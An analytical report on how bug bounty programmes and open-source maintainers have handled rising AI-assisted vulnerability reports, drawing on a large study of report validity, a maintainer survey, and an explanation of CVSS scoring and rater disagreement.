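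For the Linux kernel, Google's Android bounty programme now concentrates on the components that Google maintains, and accepts flaws elsewhere in the kernel only with concrete proof that they are exploitable on Android or on Google's devices. A reproducer that crashes desktop Linux every time may therefore not be enough. The rule excludes accurate reports of bugs that don't matter on a phone, but it leaves most of the work to the reporter, who has to adapt the demonstration to the right device. Google also strongly encourages reporters to propose a patch for most Android vulnerabilities.

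Google expected to keep receiving valid reports. It paid a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. It raised the top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack that persistently compromises the Pixel phone's security chip without any action by the user. It also prioritised flaws that AI tools have trouble finding.

Chrome took a similar approach in July. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to find, triage and patch vulnerabilities. The programme now encourages outsiders to look for bugs that those internal tools are likely to miss, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Someone who sends a flawless reproducer may well learn that Google's own scanner had already found the bug, and has no way to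 check before submitting.

### The Internet Bug Bounty and Node.js

The Internet Bug Bounty required stronger proof than any of Google's programmes, but it still closed. HackerOne runs the fund, which pools money from software companies and has paid out more than $1.5 million. Under the rules that HackerOne (2026) replaced in March, the fund paid only after a project had acknowledged, fixed and publicly disclosed the flaw. The public notice had to include the finder's name, a severity rating and an identifier such as a CVE number. If several people had reported the same flaw, only the first could claim the reward.

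Almost no false positive could pass that test, so the rule protected the fund's money well. It did nothing to protect the time of the project's maintainers, who did all the checking. Reporters had to send a claim to the project before they could qualify for a reward, so maintainers also received the worthless claims. The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, so maintainers earned something when a report was right and nothing for the hours they spent on the others.

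HackerOne stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026, though it continued to process those it already had. SecurityWeek and Paganini both link the pause to a flood of AI-assisted reports, but HackerOne did not complain about false reports in its own notice. It said that "the balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted", meaning that people were finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. According to a news story that Blizine (2026) republished, a reporter asked in late May whether AI-generated reports had played a part. A spokesperson did not answer directly but confirmed that the pause was still in force.

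If HackerOne's explanation is right, requiring stricter proof would not have helped, because it removes false reports but leaves all the true ones, which take far longer to deal with. Paying for repairs would address that problem more directly.

Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, lost its bounty as a result. Its volunteers had paid rewards through the fund since 2016 and had no budget of their own. They explained in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, posted at the start of April, that the decision was not theirs. They still accept and triage reports through HackerOne, with the same disclosure policy and response times, and will reconsider rewards if they find dedicated funding. None of their later announcements, up to the one for the alpha version of Node.js 27, restores the rewards.

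Node.js maintainers were already busy when the bounty money stopped. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js, described a surge in AI-driven vulnerability reports between December 2025 and March 2026. In the same months it coordinated two Node.js releases that fixed 17 CVEs, so at least some of the reports were useful.

Node.js may be a better test than curl of how rewards affect the quality of reports. curl dropped its rewards and changed platform at the same time, whereas Node.js lost its rewards because of a decision made elsewhere and stayed on HackerOne. If Node.js's share of valid reports rose sharply in April, the rewards had probably affected quality. The Node.js team did not publish those figures with its announcement, and a new rule about who could submit reports would complicate the comparison.

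### Rules about the reporter

The title of a Node.js announcement indicates that the project requires reporters to have a minimum Signal, HackerOne's measure of how well a user's previous reports have fared. HackerOne can apply this rule automatically, so maintainers spend no time on the reports it blocks.

GitHub has also changed who can report what. In July 2026, after a flood of AI-generated reports, it split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Private schemes usually admit only researchers the company has invited, so they too rely on a person's record.

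A reporter's good record makes a report more likely to be true, but it doesn't prove the specific claim. The false WebSocket report that Stenberg spent most of a day on came from an account with a decent reputation. Requiring a good record also excludes first-time reporters who have found a real vulnerability, unless the project gives them another way to submit it.

The Linux kernel's developers apply their reproducibility rule to every report, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They want bugs found with AI reported publicly but without the reproducer, so a maintainer may have to ask for it privately.

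### Who checks and what still gets through

The requirements differ mainly in who has to do the work.

| What the reporter needs | Who checks it | False reports it stops | False reports that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input that makes an existing OSS-Fuzz target fail | Google's triagers | Invented crashes; crashes from a reporter's own faulty harness | Harmless crashes; faults in the existing target |
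| Merged patch | The project's maintainers, then Google | Most claims about code that works correctly | Ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities |
| Short Chrome report with a reproducer | Google's triagers and AI tools | Failures that do not happen | Crashes with little effect on security |
| Proof of exploitability on Android or a Google device | Google's triagers | Kernel bugs that do not endanger the device | Probably few |
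| Published advisory (Internet Bug Bounty) | The project's maintainers | Everything the maintainers reject | The maintainers' own mistakes |
| Minimum HackerOne Signal | HackerOne, automatically | Reports from accounts with poor records | False reports from accounts with good records |

Requiring a reproducer is most justified when the triager can run it easily and the result is clear. Reproducers are now so easy to produce that the requirement hardly burdens an honest reporter with a good tool, but this also means the effort no longer deters careless reporters. The requirement is useful because a triager can run the reproducer and find that the report is wrong, which even a well-written description doesn't allow.

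Requiring a crash in every report would be a mistake, because some real flaws are hard to trigger on demand and others cause no crash. A race condition, for example, may appear only when two operations overlap by a few microseconds, and a reproducer that works once in 10,000 attempts will look broken to a triager who tries it ten times. A program that fails to check a user's permissions can show a file to the wrong person without crashing, and an ordinary fuzz target will not catch the error. Google avoided much of this difficulty by limiting its March rule to memory corruption, which sanitizers can detect.

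A reproducer can also be faulty, even when it runs through a harness that a project has used for years. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* summarises an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses. The auditors checked whether each harness had sound logic, used the library's interface correctly, respected the security boundary and entered the code at a suitable point. They filed 53 fixes, of which maintainers had verified or merged 45. The audit also caught 14 false positives.

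This matters for Google's March rule because the rule's standard of proof was an existing OSS-Fuzz target. If a target calls a function with data that no attacker could supply, the resulting crash is repeatable but isn't a vulnerability. The audit also uncovered two bugs in the projects under test, one of them 25 years old, so faulty harnesses can hide real flaws too. Still, most of the harnesses evidently needed no fix, and an established harness that many people can inspect is better evidence than one a reporter has just written.

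Any proof rule loses some true reports, and the practical question is what it would cost to recover them. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are real, and a full check takes two hours. A reproducer rule might pass 40 of the real ones and 30 of the false ones:

- checking the 70 that pass takes 140 hours, or 3.5 hours per vulnerability found;
- checking the 930 that fail takes 1,860 hours and finds the other ten, at 186 hours each.

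The numbers are invented and leave out the time spent running reproducers, but when genuine reports are this rare, the gap will usually be large. Few volunteer projects could justify spending 186 hours to find a low-severity flaw, though they might for a critical one. That is a good reason to let triagers waive the rule when a report without a reproducer describes a serious flaw and supports it with a specific, checkable argument.

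Closing the channel takes no hours but loses all 50. Other organisations have done this or something close to it. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports". It also gives a rare figure for the increase. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. The figure doesn't measure the effect of any rule against such reports.

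Node.js paused its rewards but still accepts reports, whereas Google's open-source programme has stopped both paying for and accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Google directs researchers to its other bounties or to its Patch Rewards Program. Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules* offer money for demonstrable security improvements to open-source projects, and Rudra gives the range as $100 to $15,000 for patches that have stayed in place for a month. Paying for patches addresses HackerOne's concern about repairs better than paying for findings does, and Google avoids paying for imaginary flaws. However, maintainers still have to review every patch, and a person who can find a flaw but can't write an acceptable fix earns nothing from the programme.

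## What large samples of bug reports and maintainer surveys show

curl and Google changed their rules because machine-written reports had become a problem for them, so their experience may not be typical. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit*, looked at a much wider group of projects. They collected 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received in their public trackers between January 2024 and September 2026, and found signs of AI use in 3,000 of them.

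Most of these reports are about ordinary bugs. Liu and colleagues call a report valid if the maintainers confirmed the bug, whether or not it affected security. By that standard, nearly all of curl's OSS-Scanner findings would count as valid, although few were vulnerabilities.

### Choosing and labelling the reports

Liu and colleagues took the 100 most-starred GitHub projects in each of eight programming languages. They kept the 376 that had at least one new tracker entry in 2026 and between 500 and 4,000 entries over the whole period. They drew 100 of these at random and added the Linux kernel because it is so well known.

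The upper limit stops a few huge projects from dominating the results, but it may also exclude projects whose trackers were flooded with AI reports. The lower limit excludes quiet projects, probably including most of those with a single maintainer.

The trackers contained 171,819 entries, many of them feature requests or support questions. A language model, GLM 5.3, picked out the bug reports. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the model every time. The model then read each report and its discussion, and recorded how the bug was found, what AI had done, how complete the report was and what the maintainers decided. For labels that needed explicit evidence, the model had to extract the supporting text.

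A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, labelled everything again under the same instructions, and the reviewers settled disagreements by reading the original discussions. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, but if both misread the same kind of comment, the error probably stayed in the data. Liu and colleagues don't say how often the two models agreed.

Of the 3,000 AI-involved reports, 2,508 came from people who had run into the bug and used AI to help with the report. In another 396, an AI tool had discovered the bug. In the other 96, maintainers suspected that a machine had written the report, but nobody confirmed it. All reports outside these 3,000 were classed as "Other", including those whose authors used AI and left no sign of it.

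AI-involved reports rose from 0.7% of all bug reports in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and reached 11.1% in September. Some of this growth may reflect reporters becoming more willing to mention AI. AI-discovered bugs were almost absent until recently, with 23 reports in 2025 and 372 in the first nine months of 2026. About half of them were found by reading source code, compared with 6% of the bugs in the Other group, most of which people found while using the software.

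### Complete reports and correct reports

The model checked each report for seven things: a summary, the affected component, the conditions that trigger the bug, steps to reproduce it, what happened, what should have happened, and the software version and environment. It rated 51% of AI-involved reports as highly complete, compared with 34% of the others.

Part of that gap comes from differences between projects and time periods. People use AI more in some projects than in others, and more in 2026 than in 2024, so Liu and colleagues compared AI-involved reports with other reports to the same project in the same quarter. The gap fell to 8.72 percentage points, about half its original size, but remained statistically significant. AI-involved reports were also longer, with a median of 2,573 characters compared with 1,636 for other reports.

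Among reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, 61% of the AI-involved ones were valid, against 51% of the others. The same adjustment removed this lead, which came from the projects and quarters in which people used AI. Within the same project and quarter, AI-involved reports were 0.37 percentage points less likely to be valid, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference.

The adjusted difference in the share of reports that maintainers rejected was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 percentage points lower to 1.6 points higher for AI-involved reports. Because the sample is large enough to keep this interval narrow, AI-involved reports were probably not much worse than other reports to the same projects, at least where the AI use was visible.

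Two of the study's examples show that a report's polish is a poor guide to its accuracy. In January 2026, the Browser-use project, which lets AI models operate a web browser, received ten security findings from a tool called Argus Security, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the report, a review by several AI agents had already reduced the false positives. One finding was that an attacker might control a web address the program fetches, but the address was hard-coded. In March, someone reported to the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that a check for missing keys worked backwards. The reporter said they had no expertise in the processor involved and that Claude had found the problem. A maintainer confirmed the bug, apologised and promised a fix with tests.

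Maintainers were somewhat more likely to cite incorrect technical claims or a failure they could not reproduce when rejecting AI-involved reports than when rejecting other reports. For bugs that AI had discovered, incorrect claims were 14.44 percentage points more common among the rejections. This is consistent with AI tools having found most of these bugs by reading code, because a reader who misses the check that makes code safe can mistake it for a bug.

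### Reports without a verdict

More than four in ten of the reports never got a clear verdict from maintainers, and the validity rate depends heavily on how those reports are counted. The last column gives the rate if every undecided report had turned out to be valid.

| Reports | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid among decided | Highest possible valid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI discovered the bug (396) | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% | 87.9% |
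| AI assisted a person (2,508) | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Maintainers suspected AI (96) | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% | 63.5% |
| All AI-involved (3,000) | 31.2% | 20.0% | 48.8% | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| Other (117,918) | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% | 72.2% |

The confirmation rate for AI-discovered reports depends heavily on whether undecided reports are counted. Maintainers confirmed 101 reports, rejected 48 and left 247 undecided. The confirmed reports make up 25.5% of all 396, which is below the rate for the Other group, but 67.8% of the 149 with a verdict, which is the highest figure in that column.

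The first of these results is worse for AI-discovered reports when they are compared with other reports from the same project and quarter. Their valid rate was then 10.92 points lower, a significant difference (confidence interval 2.5 to 16.8 points lower). Among reports that had received a verdict, their valid rate was only 3.73 points lower, well within chance, and maintainers did not reject significantly more of them. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from missing verdicts rather than wrong reports.

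Nobody knows how many of the 247 are real bugs. Of the 160 AI-discovered reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comment. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a bug that no user has run into, particularly when no person is available to answer questions about it. That is plausible, but a report would also lack a verdict if a maintainer fixed the bug and closed the report without commenting, because the verdict labels come from replies. Many of the reports were also only weeks or months old when data collection ended on 24 October.

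It is also unclear whether 67.8% is too high or too low. If maintainers mostly answer reports that look promising, the undecided reports are worse than the decided ones, and the figure is too high. If they mostly answer reports they can refute quickly, it is too low.

In the study, the valid share of AI-involved reports with a verdict rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter, after adjusting for project and for what the AI had done. Over the same period, the share of reports without a verdict grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026, so part of the rise could come from maintainers leaving more of the bad reports unanswered.

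A rough calculation suggests that the increase in undecided reports explains only a small part of the rise in validity. Suppose half of the decided reports in 2024 were valid, so that out of every 100 reports 28.5 were valid, 28.5 invalid and 43 undecided. If the nine extra undecided reports were all invalid ones that maintainers no longer bothered to reject, validity among decided reports would rise from 50% to 59%. The measured trend is a rise of about 37 points between mid-2024 and spring 2026. For the undecided reports to explain most of that, maintainers would have had to change considerably which reports they answered.

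The improvement is therefore probably real, and it is consistent with curl's recovery in early 2026. It is less certain that better AI caused the improvement, because Liu and colleagues estimated the trend only for AI-involved reports, and other reports to the same projects may have improved too.

### Which uses of AI went with valid reports

Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 68,773 reports with a verdict. For each feature, the regression estimates how strongly it is associated with a valid verdict when the other features in the model stay the same, expressed as an odds ratio.

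The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 60 of 100 reports are valid, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio multiplies those odds:

- for AI help with reproducing or testing the bug, the odds ratio was 2.25, which turns 1.5 into 3.375, or a 77% chance of being valid;
- for AI help with diagnosing the cause, it was 1.42, which gives 68%;
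- for AI help with writing the report, it was 1.05, which gives 61%.

In this example, an odds ratio of 2.25 means that the chance of a report being valid goes from 60% to 77%. The report is a little over a quarter more likely to be valid, not 2.25 times as likely.

The estimate for reproduction is imprecise because few people used AI that way. Among the 2,084 AI-assisted reports that specified what the AI had done, about 13% mentioned reproduction or testing, compared with 56% for diagnosis and 33% for writing. The confidence interval for reproduction runs from 1.16 to 4.38, so in the same example the true figure could be from 63% to 87%. The interval for writing, 0.78 to 1.41, includes 1, which means no association.

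The contrast between reproduction and writing is expected now that good prose is no longer evidence that a report is valid. But these are associations, and they have at least two possible explanations. Some reporters may have run a test, seen nothing happen and dropped the report, in which case requiring a reproducer from everyone would raise the share of valid reports. Alternatively, careful people may both run tests and judge bugs better, in which case a requirement would not make anyone else more careful. The first explanation seems likely to account for at least part of the result, since the purpose of reproduction is to discard claims that fail a test.

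How people found a bug was more strongly associated with its validity than most uses of AI were. Compared with bugs found in normal use, bugs found through source code review had an odds ratio of 2.82, and those found through fuzzing had one of 2.78. For conventional static analysers, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it, the ratio was 1.09 and not significant. Omitting the affected component was associated with a larger drop in the odds of validity (odds ratio 0.67) than omitting the steps to reproduce the bug (0.83). Maintainers still confirmed 45% of the decided reports that lacked those steps, so a rule rejecting all such reports would have discarded many real bugs.

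### Faulty reproducers in valid reports

Maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-written reproducers (8 of 34), compared with 5.14% of other reproducers. The small sample makes the true rate for AI-written reproducers very uncertain, but the gap is too large to be chance. When they were compared with other reproducers from the same quarter, the odds ratio for rejection was 8.16 (interval 3.15 to 18.86).

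The difference in rejection rates also depends on which reproducers are counted. Maintainers asked for more information, rather than using or rejecting the reproducer, for 58% of the ordinary reproducers and 38% of the AI-written ones. Excluding those cases, they rejected 38% of the AI-written reproducers and 16% of the others, and the ratio between the rates falls from more than four to a little over two.

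AI help with reproduction was associated with valid reports even though maintainers rejected many AI-written reproducers, because a maintainer can reject a reproducer and still confirm the bug, perhaps after writing a better test. Liu and colleagues also found that maintainers rejected or corrected 33% of the technical claims and 34% of the proposed fixes in reports they had accepted as valid, so one false statement in a report does not show that the bug is imaginary.

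### The trial of 53 reports

Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of their own, about bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. Each report named the tested version and the affected component, and included a minimal reproducer, the exact commands to run and the resulting error trace. The submitters reran every reproducer on the latest version of the software. Internal reviewers checked whether the harness had used the library as its documentation allows. Every report disclosed the AI's role, and a named submitter was responsible for answering questions.

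Maintainers accepted 37 of the reports, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14 when the paper appeared. This gives two success rates:

accepted out of all reports = 37 / 53 = 69.81%

accepted out of decided reports = 37 / (37 + 2) = 94.87%

Both figures are correct. The lower one is the share of reports that maintainers had confirmed so far, and it can fall only if somebody reverses a verdict. The higher one predicts the final rate only if the undecided reports are as good as the decided ones. The final rate will lie between 70% and 96%, depending on how the 14 undecided reports are judged. With only 39 verdicts, the 94.87% is compatible with a long-run rate as low as about 83%.

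The two rejected reports described real problems. The maintainers thought one was not worth fixing, and the other caused a failure only with sanitizers switched on. Sanitizers are meant to expose such failures, so another project might well have accepted that report.

Liu and colleagues compare the 69.81% from their trial with the 25.51% for AI-discovered reports in the main sample. The shared denominator is fair, but the gap overstates what their reporting rules achieved. All 53 bugs in the trial came from fuzzing, so each report included an input that made the program fail, whereas fuzzing accounted for only 4% of the AI-discovered reports in the main sample. A better comparison for the trial's 94.87% is the 73% of fuzzing bugs that were valid among decided reports of every kind. The trial also had no control group. Measuring the effect of the rules would require submitting half of a set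 of candidate findings with the checks and half without, which would send unchecked reports to maintainers who are already short of time.

### What public trackers leave out

Vulnerability reports usually go to a private address, as they did at curl until the end of October, after the study's period had ended. Liu and colleagues counted the security reports they found but gave no separate results for them. Their figures are therefore of little use for studying the errors that matter most in security triage, such as calling a real bug a vulnerability when it isn't one or rating a small flaw critical, but they are relevant to whether maintainers can confirm that a reported failure exists.

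Undisclosed AI use is a more serious difficulty because it could change the main comparison. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. A pull request is a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews before accepting. Submitters had disclosed AI use in only 14% of the 1,786.

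That figure can't be applied to bug reports in general, because people who send slop have more reason to hide their use of AI. But it suggests that the Other group contains machine-written reports, and that these may be worse than reports whose senders disclosed using AI. If so, they lower the Other group's validity rate and make AI-involved reports look better by comparison. The finding of no difference in validity applies only to visible AI use, and the result for all AI use could be less favourable.

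### The Linux Foundation's survey

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers for its report *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Boysel and Lai, 2026). Red Hat, which sells open-source software, sponsored the report.

Anyone who saw the invitation could take the survey. According to Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, the researchers recruited through the Linux Foundation's newsletters and social media and through partners, including Red Hat. The entry page, the Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, listed a completion time of 15 to 20 minutes, a choice of English, Chinese or Japanese, and a discount on the foundation's training courses for finishing. Respondents remained anonymous. People with strong feelings about AI, for or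 against, were probably more willing to spend the time, and the sample can't show how common any view is among maintainers as a whole.

The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers said contributions had grown since generative AI arrived, compared with 69% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI slop, or 31% in the large projects.

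Rudra points out that the 25% is an estimate by 111 respondents. Nobody counted pull requests, but the foundation's own summary states as a finding that one in four pull requests is slop. The category is also somewhat vague. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as changes that are "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good changes that a machine wrote.

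The count by Raskin and colleagues is far lower than the survey figure. Maintainers marked 335 of the pull requests opened in July 2026 as slop, about one for every 30 projects in the sample. If a quarter of all pull requests to popular projects were slop, the number would be many times higher. But Raskin and colleagues could find only pull requests that maintainers had given a title or label containing a word such as "slop", and most maintainers probably close bad pull requests without marking them. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and Click, account for 42% of the total, which may reflect their labelling habits more than how much slop they receive. The true share could be almost anywhere between this count, which is a minimum, and the survey figure, which is a guess.

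In large projects, 64% of maintainers said that reviews now took longer. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a blog post with the same title as the report, describes submissions that look clean at first glance but don't fit the project's design or lack proper tests. Burnout was the most common concern among these maintainers, at 63%, ahead of the quality of contributions at 60%. The order of the two means little, because three points would be only seven people even if all 234 respondents had answered the question, and only some of them maintained large projects.

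Of the 119 people who answered the question about policy, 35% said their project formally allowed AI-assisted contributions and 10% said it banned them. Another 23% planned to write a policy, and 32% had no policy and no plans for one. About a quarter of projects had no way of checking AI-assisted contributions.

### Reported burden and measured validity

Maintainers in the survey describe a growing load of poor work, while Liu and colleagues found AI-involved bug reports to be about as valid as the rest. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the survey's slop figure concerns code changes, not bug reports. A maintainer must read and test a code change and then look after it for years, which is usually more work than dealing with a weak bug report.

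Report volume also followed a very different pattern in bug trackers than in security inboxes, judging by curl's inbox. In the 101 projects, the total number of bug reports stayed roughly stable while the AI share grew, so people seem to have been using AI for reports they might have sent anyway. At the average monthly volume, September's 11.1% would have meant about four visibly AI-involved reports per project, which would be unlikely to overwhelm a large team. However, the study's limit of 4,000 tracker entries excluded the busiest projects.

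The share of valid reports doesn't measure how much work they create for maintainers. In the first 30 days, maintainers took an average of 0.46 more actions on an AI-assisted report than on comparable reports. Other reports averaged two actions. The extra actions were mostly investigating code, trying to reproduce the failure and asking the reporter questions. Some survey respondents also said that reviews took longer, even though the reports were no less valid. A project can have more work even when its reports become more accurate, as curl did in the spring of 2026.

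AI-discovered reports received 0.93 fewer actions than comparable reports, but this doesn't show that they took less work, because Liu and colleagues counted only what maintainers wrote in the tracker. A maintainer who reads 2,800 characters about a possible fault, spends twenty minutes looking at the code and closes the page without replying is counted as taking no action. The survey can capture that burden because maintainers describe how the work feels, but it doesn't measure the hours involved.

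Maintainers also report more use of AI than the trackers show. Three in four surveyed maintainers told the Linux Foundation that they use AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for logical errors. In the trackers, AI was visible in only 3.4% of maintainers' replies in the first nine months of 2026. Over the whole study, bots wrote about two-thirds of the AI-involved replies. The survey and tracker figures don't conflict, because the survey figure is a share of people and the tracker figure is a share of replies, and a maintainer who asks a model to explain a report has no reason to mention it in the reply. Reporters can also use AI without mentioning it, so the 8.3% of reports with visible AI involvement is a lower limit on the share whose reporters used it.

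## How closely human and machine raters agree on severity

CISA rated curl's cookie vulnerability 7.5 out of 10 (High), while curl's own team rated it Low, although both accepted that the flaw was real. Researchers have studied such disagreements mainly through CVSS because it splits a severity rating into eight judgments, so they can see which ones two raters made differently.

### The arithmetic of a CVSS score

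The non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains CVSS. Most of the research uses version 3, whose current revision, 3.1, dates from 2019. The main output of CVSS is the base score, which rates a flaw's severity in general, not on one company's machines. The rater chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, and a formula turns these values into a score. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the weight of each value.

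| Metric | What the rater judges | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special conditions or preparation | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else must do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
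| Scope (S) | Whether the attack reaches beyond the flawed component's own security authority | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much secrecy, correctness or service the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

If Scope is Unchanged, the formula is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

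A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

A flaw scores 9.8, which is Critical, if anyone can exploit it over a network at will, without logging in or needing a user's help, and it causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The expression in square brackets is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, so the impact is 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If a user has to open a file first, exploitability falls to 2.84 and the score to 8.8. If the attacker instead needs an administrator's rights, exploitability falls to 1.23 and the score to 7.2. Both scores are High, so one disputed judgment can move a flaw out of the Critical band.

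Two disputed judgments can explain the whole gap between the ratings of curl's cookie flaw. The formula gives 7.5 for a network flaw that is easy to exploit and whose only effect is a total loss of availability. A rater who thought the crash caused only a partial loss would get 5.3. A rater who also thought the attack depended on what lay next to the memory block, and so chose High complexity, would get 3.7, which is Low. curl's team did not use the formula, but raters who understood the flaw could still arrive at either 7.5 or 3.7.

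When Scope is Changed, the formula uses a steeper impact curve and higher weights for Privileges Required, and multiplies the total by 1.08. The flaw that scored 9.8 then scores 10.0.

FIRST replaced Scope in version 4.0 of CVSS. Raters now judge the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any downstream systems. The security company Sophos lists three values for User Interaction (None, Passive and Active) and a new metric, Attack Requirements, next to Attack Complexity. Radical Notion's *How is a CVSS score calculated?* explains that a lookup table of score groups replaces the formula. The rating studies below all used version 3 or older, so they can't show whether these changes reduced disagreement.

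### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of flaws that two raters put in the same category. This percentage can be high even when chance accounts for most of the agreement. Suppose two people each rate 80 of 100 flaws "high" and give the same rating to 80 of them. If each had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, both would say "high" for 64% of flaws (0.8 × 0.8) and "not high" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance.

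Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The low value here reflects disagreement about which flaws were less than high severity. Each rater put 20 flaws in that group, but they agreed on only ten of them, so the ratings would be a very unreliable guide to which flaws a project could fix later.

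Kappa also depends on the mix of flaws in the sample, so values from different samples are hard to compare. If both raters had called half the flaws high and still agreed on 80%, the agreement expected by chance would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Ordinary kappa also counts a disagreement between low and critical the same as one between low and medium, though weighted versions correct this.

Neither measure tests whether the raters are right. Two people who misread a definition in the same way will agree perfectly.

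### Ratings by experienced users

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 active CVSS users, who had used it for 6.5 years on average. Each person rated four security issues from short written descriptions. The study focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope because experts had said these metrics often caused disagreement, and it used common types of flaw that were likely to provoke it. The results therefore show how much experienced users can disagree about common flaws, which is probably more than they disagree on average.

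The table compares the raters' choices with the answers in FIRST's guidance. The last column shows how often two random raters would agree, calculated from the split in choices. If 60% choose one value and 40% the other, they would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

| Issue | Metric | FIRST's answer | Share who chose it | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious image in a PDF, opened in Chrome | Attack Vector | Network | about 70% | 58% |
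| Malicious PDF, opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | about 60% | 52% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 76% | 64% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 58% | 51% |
| The two cross-site scripting flaws | Scope | Changed | about 40% | 52% |
| Three other flaws | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% | 52% |

The two PDF flaws, one in a browser and one in Acrobat, look almost the same to a user, who opens a malicious file and loses control of the program. FIRST's guidance classifies the browser flaw as a network attack and the Acrobat flaw as a local one, because Acrobat opens a file that is already on the computer. As a result, the browser flaw scores 8.8 for severity and the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8.

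Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a website. A reflected attack requires the victim to click a crafted link, while a stored attack runs for every visitor because the code is already on the page. FIRST counts visiting a page that contains stored code as user interaction, but more than four in ten raters did not. The Passive value in CVSS 4.0 looks well suited to this case.

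Raters agreed least on Scope. About 60% of them chose Unchanged for every flaw, so the majority was wrong on the two scripting flaws, where the correct answer was Changed. One participant wrote that ten people's opinions on Scope amount to "10 coin tosses". Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for random choices. It was below 0.1 for Scope on all five flaws.

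Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same issues again, mixed with two they had not seen before. Of these participants, 68% put at least one repeated issue in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, 27 going up and 24 going down, so people had not become generally stricter or more lenient. Half of the repeated ratings concerned weaknesses that arguably aren't vulnerabilities, such as a server that reveals its version number. Without them, the share that changed is 42%.

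Raters who score the same vulnerability differently on different occasions will also disagree with other raters. Studies that compare two organisations' scores only once, and treat every difference as a difference of opinion, probably count some of this inconsistency as disagreement.

Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how often participants matched FIRST's guidance. Those who consulted the documents while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read them, and a typical assessment took five minutes. Some definitions also differ from ordinary usage. Availability, for example, covers whether the service runs, not whether its data can be reached, and 57% of participants got this wrong. A few participants worked backwards from the score they wanted, including one who admitted to choosing a physical attack vector to force a low score.

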